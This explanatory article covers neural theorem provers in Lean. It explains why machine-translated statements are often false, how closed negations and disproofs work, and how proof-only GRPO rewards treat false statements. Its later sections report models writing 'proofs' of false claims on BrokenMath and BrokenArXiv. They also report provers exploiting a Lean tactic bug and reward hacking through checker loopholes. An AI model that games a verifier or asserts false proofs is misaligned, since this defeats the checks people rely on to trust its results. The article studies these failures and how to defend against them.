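# Disproving false formal statements instead of forcing proofs in neural theorem provers

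## Why are neural theorem provers given false statements?

A neural theorem prover uses a trained neural network to propose mathematical proofs, or single steps of proofs. A proof assistant, a program in which statements and proofs are written as code, then checks them. Provers need a large supply of statements to train on, and many of the statements they get are false, often because a machine translated them badly from ordinary mathematical text. A false statement has no proof, so a prover that can only look for proofs searches until it reaches its limit and finds nothing. The same thing happens with a true statement that is too hard for the prover. Some developers therefore have their provers also look for a disproof, which is a machine-checked proof of the statement's negation.

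### Lean, its kernel and the provers

The usual proof assistant in this field is Lean, and most work in Lean relies on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof, describes a finished Lean proof as a data structure that encodes the whole argument from the axioms to the conclusion. People rarely write that structure by hand. They apply tactics, small programs that each close the current goal or break it into easier ones, and Lean assembles the full proof from the results. The kernel, a small core of the software, then accepts or rejects the proof by the same rules whether a person or a neural network wrote it.

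Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A file containing `sorry` still compiles, with a warning. A prover normally receives a statement followed by `sorry`, which it has to replace with a proof the kernel accepts. Compiling with `sorry` shows that the code parses and the types fit together (no one has added a number to a set, for instance), but it does not show whether the statement is true.

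Provers come in two main designs. AlphaProof works tactic by tactic. Its network reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses both outputs to choose which branch of a tree of partial proofs to extend. DeepSeek-Prover writes an entire proof at once and starts over if Lean rejects it. Researchers compare such systems by pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reported 46.3% with 64 attempts per problem and 50.0% with 65,536 on the test half of miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly school-level competition problems. AlphaProof later reached 99.6% on a corrected version of the same test.

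Both systems improve by learning from their own successes. DeepSeek-Prover used expert iteration. In each round, the model attempts many statements, the checker discards the failed attempts, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest. AlphaProof used reinforcement learning, in which a network receives a numerical reward for its actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn higher rewards. Its reward is −1 for every tactic, so a short proof scores better than a long one. Neither network learns anything from a failed attempt, so a statement on which every attempt fails uses compute without improving the network.

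### A false statement that compiles

Suppose a textbook asks the reader to show that if a and b are real numbers and b is not 0, then dividing a by b and multiplying the result by b gives back a. A translator might produce this:

```lean
theorem div_then_mul (a b : ℝ) : (a / b) * b = a := by
  sorry
```

The code names the theorem, introduces two arbitrary real numbers, and puts the claim about them after the colon. It omits the condition that b is not 0. On paper the omission would do little harm, because a / 0 has no value and any reader would supply the condition. In Lean, however, a function must return something for every input of the right type, and the library's convention is that division by zero returns 0. If a = 1 and b = 0, then a / b is 0, multiplying by b gives 0 again, and the claim becomes 0 = 1.

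So the formal statement is false, although the exercise behind it is correct and easy. The repair is one hypothesis:

```lean
theorem div_then_mul' (a b : ℝ) (hb : b ≠ 0) : (a / b) * b = a := by
  sorry
```

Both versions compile. Nothing in Lean's output tells them apart until someone tries to prove them.

Division is the most familiar of these conventions, but Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) list others in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. For example, the real-number square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives. They ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five well-known Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates. Of the 4,833 warnings, the largest class (1,518) concerned division, remainders or inverses where the checker could not establish that the divisor was nonzero. A warning is not a confirmed error,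 since the divisor may be guaranteed nonzero by something the checker does not examine. On one benchmark, a language model that reread the flagged code dismissed about a third of the warnings it reviewed. Still, the counts suggest that the division example is closer to a typical hazard than a rare one.

The same hazard can be much harder to see. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a textbook statement that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The Lean translation looks word-for-word but is false, because Mathlib assigns an inverse to every square matrix and uses the zero matrix when no ordinary inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis but does not contain the identity. On a scale of 0 to 10, three human reviewers scored the translation's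 faithfulness 10, 5 and 2, and one of the two language models used as judges also gave it 10.

### Why the statements come from machines

Experts could write better statements, but not enough of them. A board-game program such as AlphaZero, on which AlphaProof's design is modeled, can start every training game from the same position and still encounter a wide variety of positions. In mathematics, as Hubert and colleagues point out, each statement is its own starting point, so the range of what a prover can learn depends on the range of statements it receives. Statements also become less useful as training progresses. Once AlphaProof could prove a problem reliably, the training system lowered that problem's priority because AlphaProof had little left to learn from it.

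AlphaProof's developers had about 3,500 problems that people had formalized, meaning translated into Lean by hand, which was too few for training at this scale. They also had around 1 million problems in ordinary language, so they used autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements or proofs. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini model turned these problems into about 80 million formal statements, an average of about 80 per problem. The developers deliberately produced several different translations of each problem to raise the chance that at least one was right, but this also made it nearly certain that the training set contained many wrong ones.

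DeepSeek-Prover used a similar but smaller pipeline. Xin and colleagues collected 869,659 problems from websites with exercises, exams and competitions, and had their model translate them into formal statements. They first removed the statements that the model graded "fair" or "poor", then those whose hypotheses contradicted each other. This left 712,073 statements.

### How often the translations go wrong

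Xin and colleagues observed that at least 20% of their model's formal statements were incorrect even after the filtering. If that rate held across the filtered set, more than 140,000 statements were defective. They cited the figure to explain wasted computation, and it led them to have the prover try to prove each statement's negation alongside the statement itself. The figure is best read as a rough lower bound from one 2024 pipeline, built on a 7-billion-parameter model that, according to its developers, struggled with translation at first.

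Later measurements are more careful, but their results differ. For AlphaProof, a panel of about three Lean experts judged one translation of each of 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 50 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They rated 60% of the IMO translations and 64% of the Putnam translations correct. On the IMO problems, the rate was 81.3% in algebra but 33.3% in combinatorics, where a problem often describes a game or an arrangement that Mathlib has no ready-made definitions for. These translations had already been through majority voting, syntax checks and quick attempts at proof and disproof. The training problems were probably easier on average than olympiad problems, so these rates don't apply to them directly, but if even a fifth of the 80 million statements were wrong, that would be 16 million.

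A mistranslated statement can still compile. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested translation on 227 university-level statements from four open textbooks. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two language models both graded it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with search tools and access to Lean's error messages, produced 198 statements that compiled, and 131 of them passed. Human reviewers checked the other 67, and a majority confirmed that 54 of them, more than a quarter of all the statements that compiled, did not match the textbook.

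Lean's error messages were part of the problem. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and 45 of those passed the faithfulness test. With Lean's feedback, 203 compiled and 127 passed, but the number that compiled and failed the test also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that revises its code until the errors stop may have fixed the translation or changed the claim, and successful compilation doesn't show which.

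Some false statements come from guessed answers rather than ordinary mistranslation. Many competition problems ask for something ("find all n such that...") and contain no claim to prove until someone supplies the answer. In *SAGE*, Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026) had a model translate 300 competition problems, nearly all of them questions, without seeing the solutions. When the model translated in a single pass, it wrote a guessed answer into 72.6% of its formal statements. Among the rejected drafts with guessed answers, 80.6% were mathematically false. Hirtz and colleagues prefer to state that some object with the required property exists, which avoids the guess but can make the formal problem much easier than the original. AlphaProof's developers instead inserted plausible answers during translation.

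Hirtz and colleagues also measured fidelity on 175 IMO problems that the Lean community had not yet formalized. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for translation, produced a statement that compiled and satisfied an automated judge in 10.3% of cases on a single try. Their own system, which has a model criticize and repair each draft, managed 60.0%. (The shortfall includes drafts that did not compile, and those at least cannot mislead a prover.)

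The newest general models do far better on textbook material. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 statements in one pass, and GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83.3% for each model. A closer review found that most rejections came from errors by the judge or defects in the textbook statements. It attributed 1 of GPT-6 Astra's 25 rejections and 3 of Claude Opus 5.5's 29 to translation errors. The true error rates could be noticeably higher than these counts, because no one reviewed the accepted translations, Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations, and both models may have been trained on the textbooks. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is too large for these problems to explain.

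False statements will probably not disappear soon. Translating statements in bulk takes a lot of computing. AlphaProof's translation took about 100,000 days on Google's TPU chips, compared with about 80,000 for its main reinforcement learning. Developers who need tens of millions of statements therefore have a strong reason to use a model that takes less computing than the best one available. And if a source statement is false, even an accurate translation of it will be false.

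### Where the errors come from

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides the most detailed record of such errors. It describes a public repository, led by researchers at Google DeepMind and checked with unusual care, of 7,559 Lean statements drawn largely from research mathematics, including 1,642 open problems. It defines a misformalization as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement. The maintainers sort misformalizations into three levels by where the error arose. An error is at the translation level if the formalizer mistranslated an informal text that was accurate and explicit, at the underspecified level if the text was accurate but left something out, and at the source level if the text itself was not what its author intended. These levels divide into six types, and by the paper's count contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations.

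| Level | Type | What goes wrong | An example from the repository | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean parses the code differently from what its writer meant | A misplaced bracket moves "equals infinity" inside a limit | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean represents a type or an operation | "All coefficients are odd" also covers the zero coefficients above a polynomial's degree | 103 (35%) |
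| Translation | Misrepresentation | The translation changes the claim, for example through a wrong quantifier or a lost hypothesis | A hypothesis in the source text is absent from the code, and the statement becomes disprovable | 140 (48%) |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on something that specialists take for granted | A question meant for all sufficiently large N becomes a claim about every N | 23 (8%) |
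| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as the literature repeated it | "Equal to" replaces "at most" in a condition on infinite graphs | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine error or is plainly not as intended | A problem of Paul Erdős lacks an upper bound and becomes trivial | 1 (0.3%) |

Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. The division example above is one of them, a misrepresentation, because the textbook stated that b is not 0 and the code omitted it. If the textbook had left the condition unstated, the same line of Lean would count as an implicit convention. If the translator had omitted it on purpose, believing that Lean refuses to divide by zero, it would be a semantic error. The taxonomy classifies statements by how they went wrong, so readers cannot always tell the type from the code alone.

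The counts cover only errors that someone noticed and fixed, so they are not error rates. They come from a collection where people wrote the early entries by hand and human reviewers check every addition, and there is no particular reason to expect the same mix of errors in machine-translated school problems. The checking has also missed some errors, as a later audit of 100 of the repository's statements showed. Still, the record shows that expert review doesn't prevent these mistakes and that most of them arise in the translation itself.

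Errors in the source problem are rarer in this record, but a careful translation reproduces them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found one in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems. The informal problem gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions are given by u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, so the problem swaps x and u. Of the 227 textbook statements that Zhang and colleagues used, 18 were either false as printed or had lost context when extracted from the book.

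### True, provable and faithful

So far, "incorrect" has covered several different faults, and the differences between them affect what a disproof can do. A formal statement is true if it holds of the mathematical objects as Lean defines them. It is provable if it has a proof that Lean's kernel would accept. It is faithful if it has the same meaning as the intended problem. Truth and provability concern only the formal statement, while faithfulness also depends on the intended problem, which is outside Lean and which no proof assistant can access.

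Truth and provability nearly coincide in practice. If Lean's axioms and kernel are sound, any statement whose proof the kernel accepts is true. The converse can fail. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms, but such cases hardly ever come up in competition mathematics. Much more often, a statement is provable but a given prover fails to prove it. When a prover finds neither a proof nor a disproof within its budget, the statement is undecided. It may be true but hard to prove, or false with a counterexample that is hard to find.

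Faithfulness is largely independent of both. The division statement without its hypothesis is unfaithful and false. A faithful translation of the ProverBench problem would also be false, because the problem itself is false. A statement can also be unfaithful and true, in which case the kernel will accept a proof of it without warning. One of DeepSeek-Prover's translations assumed that every complex number z satisfies z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1. This hypothesis is false, so the statement is vacuously true. Any conclusion follows from the hypothesis, including the intended one about the tangent of an angle.

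This also explains why the error rates above differ. DeepSeek-Prover gives its 20% figure when discussing statements that no prover could prove, so it is roughly a rate of false statements. The experts who judged AlphaProof's translations and the judges in the 2026 studies were checking for faithfulness, and some of the statements they rejected were true and provable. Neither rate can therefore be computed from the other without checking each statement.

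Which of the three properties matters depends on how the statement will be used. Someone who wants the textbook exercise solved needs a faithful statement, so the broken division theorem is useless to them. A prover in training can also use unfaithful statements. Hubert and colleagues argue that every formal statement their translator produced was a valid problem, whether or not it matched the original, because AlphaProof could try to disprove it as well as prove it.

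## What does it take to disprove a formal statement?

Before a prover can disprove a statement, someone has to write its negation in Lean. Developers can either negate the whole statement or keep the hypotheses and negate only the conclusion. The two results look alike but are not equivalent, and a prover that uses the second will miss many false statements.

### The closed negation

Most formal statements have the shape "for all x, H(x) implies C(x)". Here x stands for all the variables, H(x) for the hypotheses taken together, and C(x) for the conclusion. The negation of the whole statement can be rewritten in two steps:

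¬ ∀x (H(x) → C(x))  ⟺  ∃x ¬(H(x) → C(x))  ⟺  ∃x (H(x) ∧ ¬C(x))

The first step holds because a claim about every x fails exactly when it fails for some x. The second holds because an implication fails only when its hypothesis is true and its conclusion is false. The result is the closed negation, "some x has H(x) and not C(x)", and any such x is a counterexample. The closed negation contains every variable and hypothesis of the original, so it needs no outside assumptions.

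A counterexample refutes a general claim in any ordinary logic. Inferring that a counterexample exists because the general claim has been refuted requires classical logic, since a proof that "for all x" leads to a contradiction may not show which x fails. This rarely matters in Lean, because Mathlib is primarily classical and a prover can either refute the general claim or prove that a counterexample exists, whichever is easier.

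It is easy to get the negation wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, created false statements by deleting a necessary hypothesis from a true theorem. One of their theorems concerns a sequence of integers in which x(n) = x(n−1) − x(n−2) + x(n−3) − x(n−4) from n = 5 on, with x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211 and x(12) = 375. The theorem is that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523, which is true because the given values force x(14) to equal x(13) + 103. Without the condition on x(13), the statement is false, and a counterexample must have x(14) = 523. An earlier draft of the paper instead required x(14) ≠ 523, which is the original conclusion rather than its negation. A model produced a sequence with x(14) = 0, which met that requirement but did not disprove the statement. Li and colleagues corrected the example and thanked a reader for finding an error in their counterexample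 target. The general formula in the paper's main text still requires an x such that H(x) implies C(x), which is not the negation either, because any x that fails the hypothesis satisfies it.

### Disproving the division example

For the earlier division theorem, which lacked the condition b ≠ 0, the closed negation and a complete disproof take four lines:

```lean
theorem div_then_mul_neg : ¬ ∀ (a b : ℝ), (a / b) * b = a := by
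  intro h
  have h1 := h 1 0
  norm_num at h1
```

Lean defines "not P" as "P implies False", so the proof assumes the original theorem and derives a contradiction. The line `intro h` assumes the theorem under the name `h`, and the next line applies `h` to the counterexample a = 1, b = 0. The tactic `norm_num`, which does numerical arithmetic, reduces the result to 0 = 1 and finishes the proof.

The "some x" version states the counterexample directly:

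```lean
theorem div_then_mul_counterexample : ∃ a b : ℝ, (a / b) * b ≠ a := by
  refine ⟨1, 0, ?_⟩
  norm_num
```

This theorem has no hypotheses, so any pair of real numbers is eligible. When there are hypotheses, the prover must also show that its case meets them. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, illustrate their negation with the claim that a natural number a equal to 4 is prime. A proof added to their negated statement could run as follows:

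```lean
theorem fourIsPrimeNeg : ¬ ∀ (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4), a.Prime := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h 4 rfl
  norm_num at h1
```

Here the hypothesis is 4 = 4, which `rfl` proves. The same requirement stops a prover from reusing b = 0 against the repaired division theorem. That theorem's hypothesis is b ≠ 0, so the prover would have to prove 0 ≠ 0.

Lin and colleagues produce the negation by parsing the original Lean statement, so the prover cannot influence what it must prove. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, let the model write the negation itself. Their system keeps a general-purpose language model working on a Lean file until a checker accepts the result or the money runs out. They instruct the model to negate the entire theorem literally, with every parameter and hypothesis moved inside the negation. The checker, SafeVerify, compares the result with the original statement and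 rejects disproofs of more convenient claims.

"Every parameter" includes the mathematical structures that a theorem is about. Suppose a theorem claims that multiplication commutes in every group. Its closed negation is that some group has two elements that don't commute, which is true. If the group stays outside the negation, the claim becomes that every group has two such elements, which is false for the integers under addition. Lean also sorts types into levels called universes, and a theorem may cover groups at every level. A counterexample must then exist at every level, so the prover may have to wrap a small concrete group to lift it to the right level.

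### Negating only the conclusion

The other approach keeps the variables and hypotheses and negates only the conclusion, turning "for all x, H(x) implies C(x)" into "for all x, H(x) implies not C(x)". This fixed-hypothesis form is much stronger than the closed negation, because it is true only if the conclusion fails in every case that meets the hypotheses.

Take the claim that x² > x for every real number x:

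```lean
theorem sq_gt_self (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 > x := by
  sorry

theorem sq_gt_self_fixed (x : ℝ) : ¬ x ^ 2 > x := by
  sorry

theorem sq_gt_self_closed : ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 > x := by
  intro h
  have h1 := h (1 / 2)
  norm_num at h1
```

The first theorem is false at x = 1/2, where x² is 1/4. The second is false at x = 2, where x² is 4. A prover could not prove either one, however long it searched. The third is the closed negation, and x = 1/2 proves it. The division theorem is similar. Its fixed-hypothesis form is that (a / b) · b never equals a, which is false when a and b are both 1.

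The fixed-hypothesis form works when the hypotheses leave only one possible answer. One miniF2F problem describes two classes with average exam scores of 84 and 70 and sizes in the ratio 3 to 4, so the overall average is 76. If a translator had written 77 instead, the conclusion would fail for every pair of class sizes that met the hypotheses, and a prover could show this without choosing a specific pair. Many competition problems ask for a single number, so a prover limited to this form would still catch many wrong answers. But a missing hypothesis tends to produce a statement that fails only in unusual cases such as b = 0, and the prover would usually miss these statements.

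Xin and colleagues describe DeepSeek-Prover's two searches as Γ ⊢ P and Γ ⊢ ¬P, where ⊢ means that the right side can be proved from the left. On the usual reading, Γ contains the theorem's variables and hypotheses and P is its conclusion, so Γ ⊢ ¬P is the fixed-hypothesis form. If Γ is only the background library and P is the whole statement, Γ ⊢ ¬P is the closed negation. The notation doesn't determine which form the software used. The two forms coincide if all the theorem's variables and hypotheses come after the colon in Lean, because they are then already part of P.

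One of the paper's examples shows why this matters. The task is to prove that D² = 154, where D is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, b, c), (1, 4, 9) and (3, 1, 2), and a, b and c are nonzero. Xin and colleagues propose a corrected translation in which D² = 154 for all nonzero a, b and c. But the determinant is −a + 25b − 11c, so a = b = c = 1 gives D = 13 and D² = 169. This counterexample shows that the corrected translation is false and proves its closed negation. The fixed-hypothesis form, that D² is never 154, is also false, since b = c = 1 and a = 14 − √154 give exactly 154.

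The model's first translation of this problem had a different fault. It assumed a single number D that equals the determinant for every choice of nonzero a, b and c. No such number exists, because the determinant is 13 at (1, 1, 1) and 12 at (2, 1, 1). The hypotheses contradict each other, so Lean would accept a proof that D² = 154 and also a proof that D² ≠ 154. The closed negation can't be proved, because that would require a D that meets the hypothesis and has D² ≠ 154. A vacuous statement has no correct disproof, so developers need a separate test for contradictory hypotheses.

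In the table, "Yes" means that a proof exists, though a given prover may not find it. The entries are correct if Lean's axioms are sound and, for the first four rows, strong enough to settle the claims involved.

| The original statement | Original | Closed negation | Fixed-hypothesis form |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and at least one case meets the hypotheses | Yes | No | No |
| False in some cases that meet the hypotheses and true in others | No | Yes | No |
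| False in every case that meets the hypotheses, and there is at least one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vacuous, so that no case meets the hypotheses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent of the axioms | No | No | Usually no |

Apart from the unusual cases in the last row, a statement is vacuous whenever its fixed-hypothesis form can be proved but its closed negation cannot. Vacuous statements are not false, so the closed negation is the better choice for catching false statements.

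### When both sides have proofs

Xin and colleagues write that a proof of either a statement or its negation shows that the other is unprovable. This always holds for the closed negation, provided that Lean is sound, but for the fixed-hypothesis form it holds only if some case meets the hypotheses.

Suppose Lean accepted a proof `p` of a statement P and a proof `d` of its closed negation. Since "not P" means "P implies False", applying `d` to `p` would give a proof of False, and any statement follows from False. Either the axioms would be inconsistent or the software would have accepted something it should have rejected. More likely causes are a disproof of a slightly different statement or a file that adds an axiom. SafeVerify guards against both by checking the finished file against a separately compiled copy of the original and allowing only Lean's three standard axioms, which concern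 equivalent propositions, choice and quotients.

The checker itself can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1 eventually leads from any positive integer to 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account, in which Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. The independently written checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one. In September the developers of Lean fixed three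 more soundness problems that AI testing had found.

These faults don't make ordinary disproofs doubtful. The division disproof, for example, takes four lines, and anyone can check it by hand. The faults matter more for a surprising disproof of a famous conjecture, and a second, independent checker should verify a disproof like that. Searching for both a proof and a disproof won't reliably expose such a fault, because the prover normally stops at the first success without testing whether the other search would also succeed.

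### When neither side has a proof

Failing to prove a statement does not disprove it. Moalla and colleagues warn their model that "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" is a fallacy. The model may switch to a disproof only if it has a concrete counterexample that Lean can check or a rigorous proof of the negation. The difficulty of the proof or a vaguely remembered result from the literature is not enough. They apply the same rule to a second model that summarizes each failed attempt. The summary must attribute the claim "the theorem is false" to the prover, because the prover would otherwise treat it as an established fact in the next round.

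A failed proof search is a good reason to check whether the statement was formalized correctly. Lin and colleagues report that human reviewers sampled unsolved problems from existing Lean datasets and found more than 80% of them incorrectly formalized. This doesn't show that any particular unproved statement is false, and some incorrect formalizations are true.

*Lean Disprove* (2026) presents a tool for coding agents that distinguishes these outcomes. It reports REFUTED only when Lean has accepted the disproof. The statement remains undecided if the tool reports WITNESS-UNCERTIFIED, which means it has a candidate counterexample that it could not get Lean to certify, or INCONCLUSIVE, which means it has no candidate.

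Some statements are independent of the axioms, meaning that the axioms prove neither the statement nor its closed negation. The continuum hypothesis is the standard example. Gödel's incompleteness theorem guarantees that such statements exist in any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. A program could in principle list every proof in order of length and check whether it proves the statement or its closed negation. It would eventually stop on any statement that the axioms settle, but it would run forever on an independent one. The running time alone would not show whether the statement was independent or the proof was just long.

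The table's last row includes "usually" because an independent statement can have a provable fixed-hypothesis form. For example, suppose the hypothesis is "the continuum hypothesis is false" and the conclusion is 0 = 1. The statement is then equivalent to the continuum hypothesis, so it is independent, but its fixed-hypothesis form has the conclusion 0 ≠ 1, which is trivial to prove. This can happen only when the axioms also leave open whether any case meets the hypotheses.

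### How much work a disproof takes

A single counterexample disproves a "for all x" statement, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Li and colleagues describe finding a counterexample as guess and check. The prover proposes a case, often an extreme or degenerate one such as b = 0, and then proves in Lean that it meets the hypotheses and fails the conclusion. For the division theorem, the check is one line of arithmetic, so nearly all the difficulty is in thinking to try b = 0.

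Ordinary programs can help guess counterexamples. Axiom Math's *disprove*, an online tool that tries to prove the negation of a Lean theorem, relies partly on Plausible, a Lean library that tests statements and generates counterexamples. The tool in *Lean Disprove* can also enumerate finite sets of cases, sample at random or call an external solver. It accepts a counterexample from outside only after Lean has checked it.

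Checking a counterexample can be harder than guessing it, though. To refute the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable, a prover can propose the absolute value function, but it must then prove that the function is continuous everywhere and has no derivative at 0. The counterexample to the sequence theorem is an infinite sequence, so the prover has to verify the rule for every n from 5 on. Li and colleagues give a sequence that repeats every ten terms, so only ten cases need checking.

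A single counterexample can't disprove a claim that something exists, because the claim's negation is that nothing of the kind does. To disprove "some rational number has square 2", a prover has to rule out every rational number, and testing a million of them contributes nothing to the proof. Hirtz and colleagues prefer existence claims as translations of competition problems, and disproving a false one also requires a proof that covers every case.

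Many statements combine the two. The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) means that for every number N there is a pair beyond N. A counterexample would be a single N, but checking it would require a proof that no pair lies beyond it. For the Collatz conjecture, the work would depend on the kind of counterexample. If some starting number led into a loop that avoids 1, a prover could disprove the conjecture by following the loop once. If the values grew forever, no finite calculation would establish it, and the prover would need a general argument about infinitely many steps.

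## What happens when only proofs are rewarded?

Developers usually train a neural theorem prover with a proof-only reward, which the prover gets only for an accepted proof of the given statement. For example, ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes a reward of 1 if Lean verifies the proof and 0 otherwise, plus a formatting penalty that encourages the model to state intermediate lemmas before the main theorem. Five months later, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) replaced the 0 with −1. Under either version, a prover has no legitimate way to get a reward of 1 on a false statement. A prover that found the counterexample a = 1, b = 0 to the broken division theorem would get the same reward as one that wrote nonsense.

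False statements also use a lot of compute, because a genuine attempt to prove one continues until it reaches the limit. For Seed-Prover 1.5, the limit is 64,000 tokens (word fragments) or 28 calls to tools such as Lean and a library search. Its average attempt was much shorter, falling from about 28,000 tokens to about 17,000 during training.

### Sixteen attempts at a false statement

Many provers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against other attempts at the same statement. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, set out the calculation. The prover writes a group of attempts, the checker gives attempt i a reward rᵢ, and the attempt's advantage is

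Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of 16 attempts. If all 16 attempts at a false statement fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes the numerator of every advantage 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so the software has to treat 0/0 as 0. All 16 advantages are then 0, and the prover learns nothing from the group. Only a separate term in the formula, which keeps the model close to its starting point, still affects the update. The same happens with a true statement that is too hard for the prover, and with an easy one that it proves in all 16 attempts.

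Now suppose one of the 16 attempts gets past the checker through a loophole. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), or about 0.242. The accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, or about 3.87, and each rejected attempt has an advantage of about −0.26. In general, if a share p of the group passes, each accepted attempt has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p).

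| Accepted attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Advantage of each rejected attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 gives the same table, because the numerator and the denominator both double. ByteDance's provers use a different method, VAPO, in which a second network predicts the reward and the prover learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. Once that network predicts failure on a statement, further failures should have almost no effect under VAPO either.

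The formula gives more weight to rare successes, which makes sense when the prover has just proved a hard theorem for the first time. But if the statement is false, any success must be faulty, and it gets the same 3.87.

Even with an advantage of 3.87, the loophole may not take over quickly, because GRPO limits how far one update can move the model. In He and colleagues' simplified analysis, a round of training raises the probability of a successful attempt by a factor of about 1.2, whatever its advantage. They also trained a version of DeepSeek-Prover with 32 attempts per problem. Training mostly raised the probability of accepted proofs that were already likely and almost never raised that of the least likely ones. Because of this effect, which they call rank bias, a rare loophole could stay rare.

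On the other hand, a trick that exploits a loophole in the checker may work on hundreds of statements, while the proof of one theorem rarely proves another. Wang and colleagues sample 1,024 statements per step and make 16,384 attempts at them, so a trick that appears in one attempt in 1,000 would turn up about 16 times per step. If its probability then grew by a factor of 1.2 each step, it would reach one half after about 34 steps. These rates are only illustrative, but Seed-Prover 1.5 trained for more than 1,000 steps.

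He and colleagues correct rank bias by cutting the reward for an accepted proof by up to a quarter, with the largest cut for the most likely proofs. With this change and a stronger pull toward the starting model, their prover solved 8,023 of 9,600 training problems in one pass, compared with 7,860 under standard settings. They assume Lean never accepts spurious solutions. If it does, the correction also favors rare exploits.

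### False claims in ordinary language

Language models readily write "proofs" of false claims when there is no checker to reject them. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had GPT-5-mini turn more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions into plausible false claims, using the known solutions as a guide. An IMO medalist on the team refined the wording and discarded claims that were meaningless or too obviously false, leaving 504. The team then gave these claims to ten models and used a language model to classify the answers. Its classifications matched the human labels on 95% of 250 hand-labeled answers.

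GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.2%, although it solved more of the original problems than most other models. On the proof-style problems, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could prove the original theorem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Petrov and colleagues conclude that models accept false premises more often on problems they find hard, but the size of the effect varies a lot between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two rates were 42.4% and 43.2%.

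*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, extends the test to research mathematics. Its BrokenArXiv benchmark has 87 statements taken from the abstracts of recent papers and altered so that they are false if the paper is right. A model passes if it says the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. In May 2026, the scores were 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4, 16.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's skill at proving true theorems did not prevent its low score, since it scored 95.2% on that year's USA Math Olympiad. But GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4, its predecessor, so models can improve at this.

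Neither benchmark shows that proof-only rewards cause this behavior. The tested models are general-purpose and learned from many kinds of data and feedback, and a request to prove a statement already implies that it is true. However, BrokenArXiv gives credit for "I cannot prove this", which earns nothing under a proof-only reward. In Lean, most false proofs of this kind would fail to compile, so they would waste computation without misleading anyone, provided the checker has no gaps.

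### How provers get around the checker

Some gaps are in the software. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug, since fixed, in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that let one tactic report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a set of Putnam competition problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect provers to exploit any loophole that increases reward, though these three proofs don't show that training had reinforced use of the bug. They recommend the strictest available verification during training as well as in final tests.

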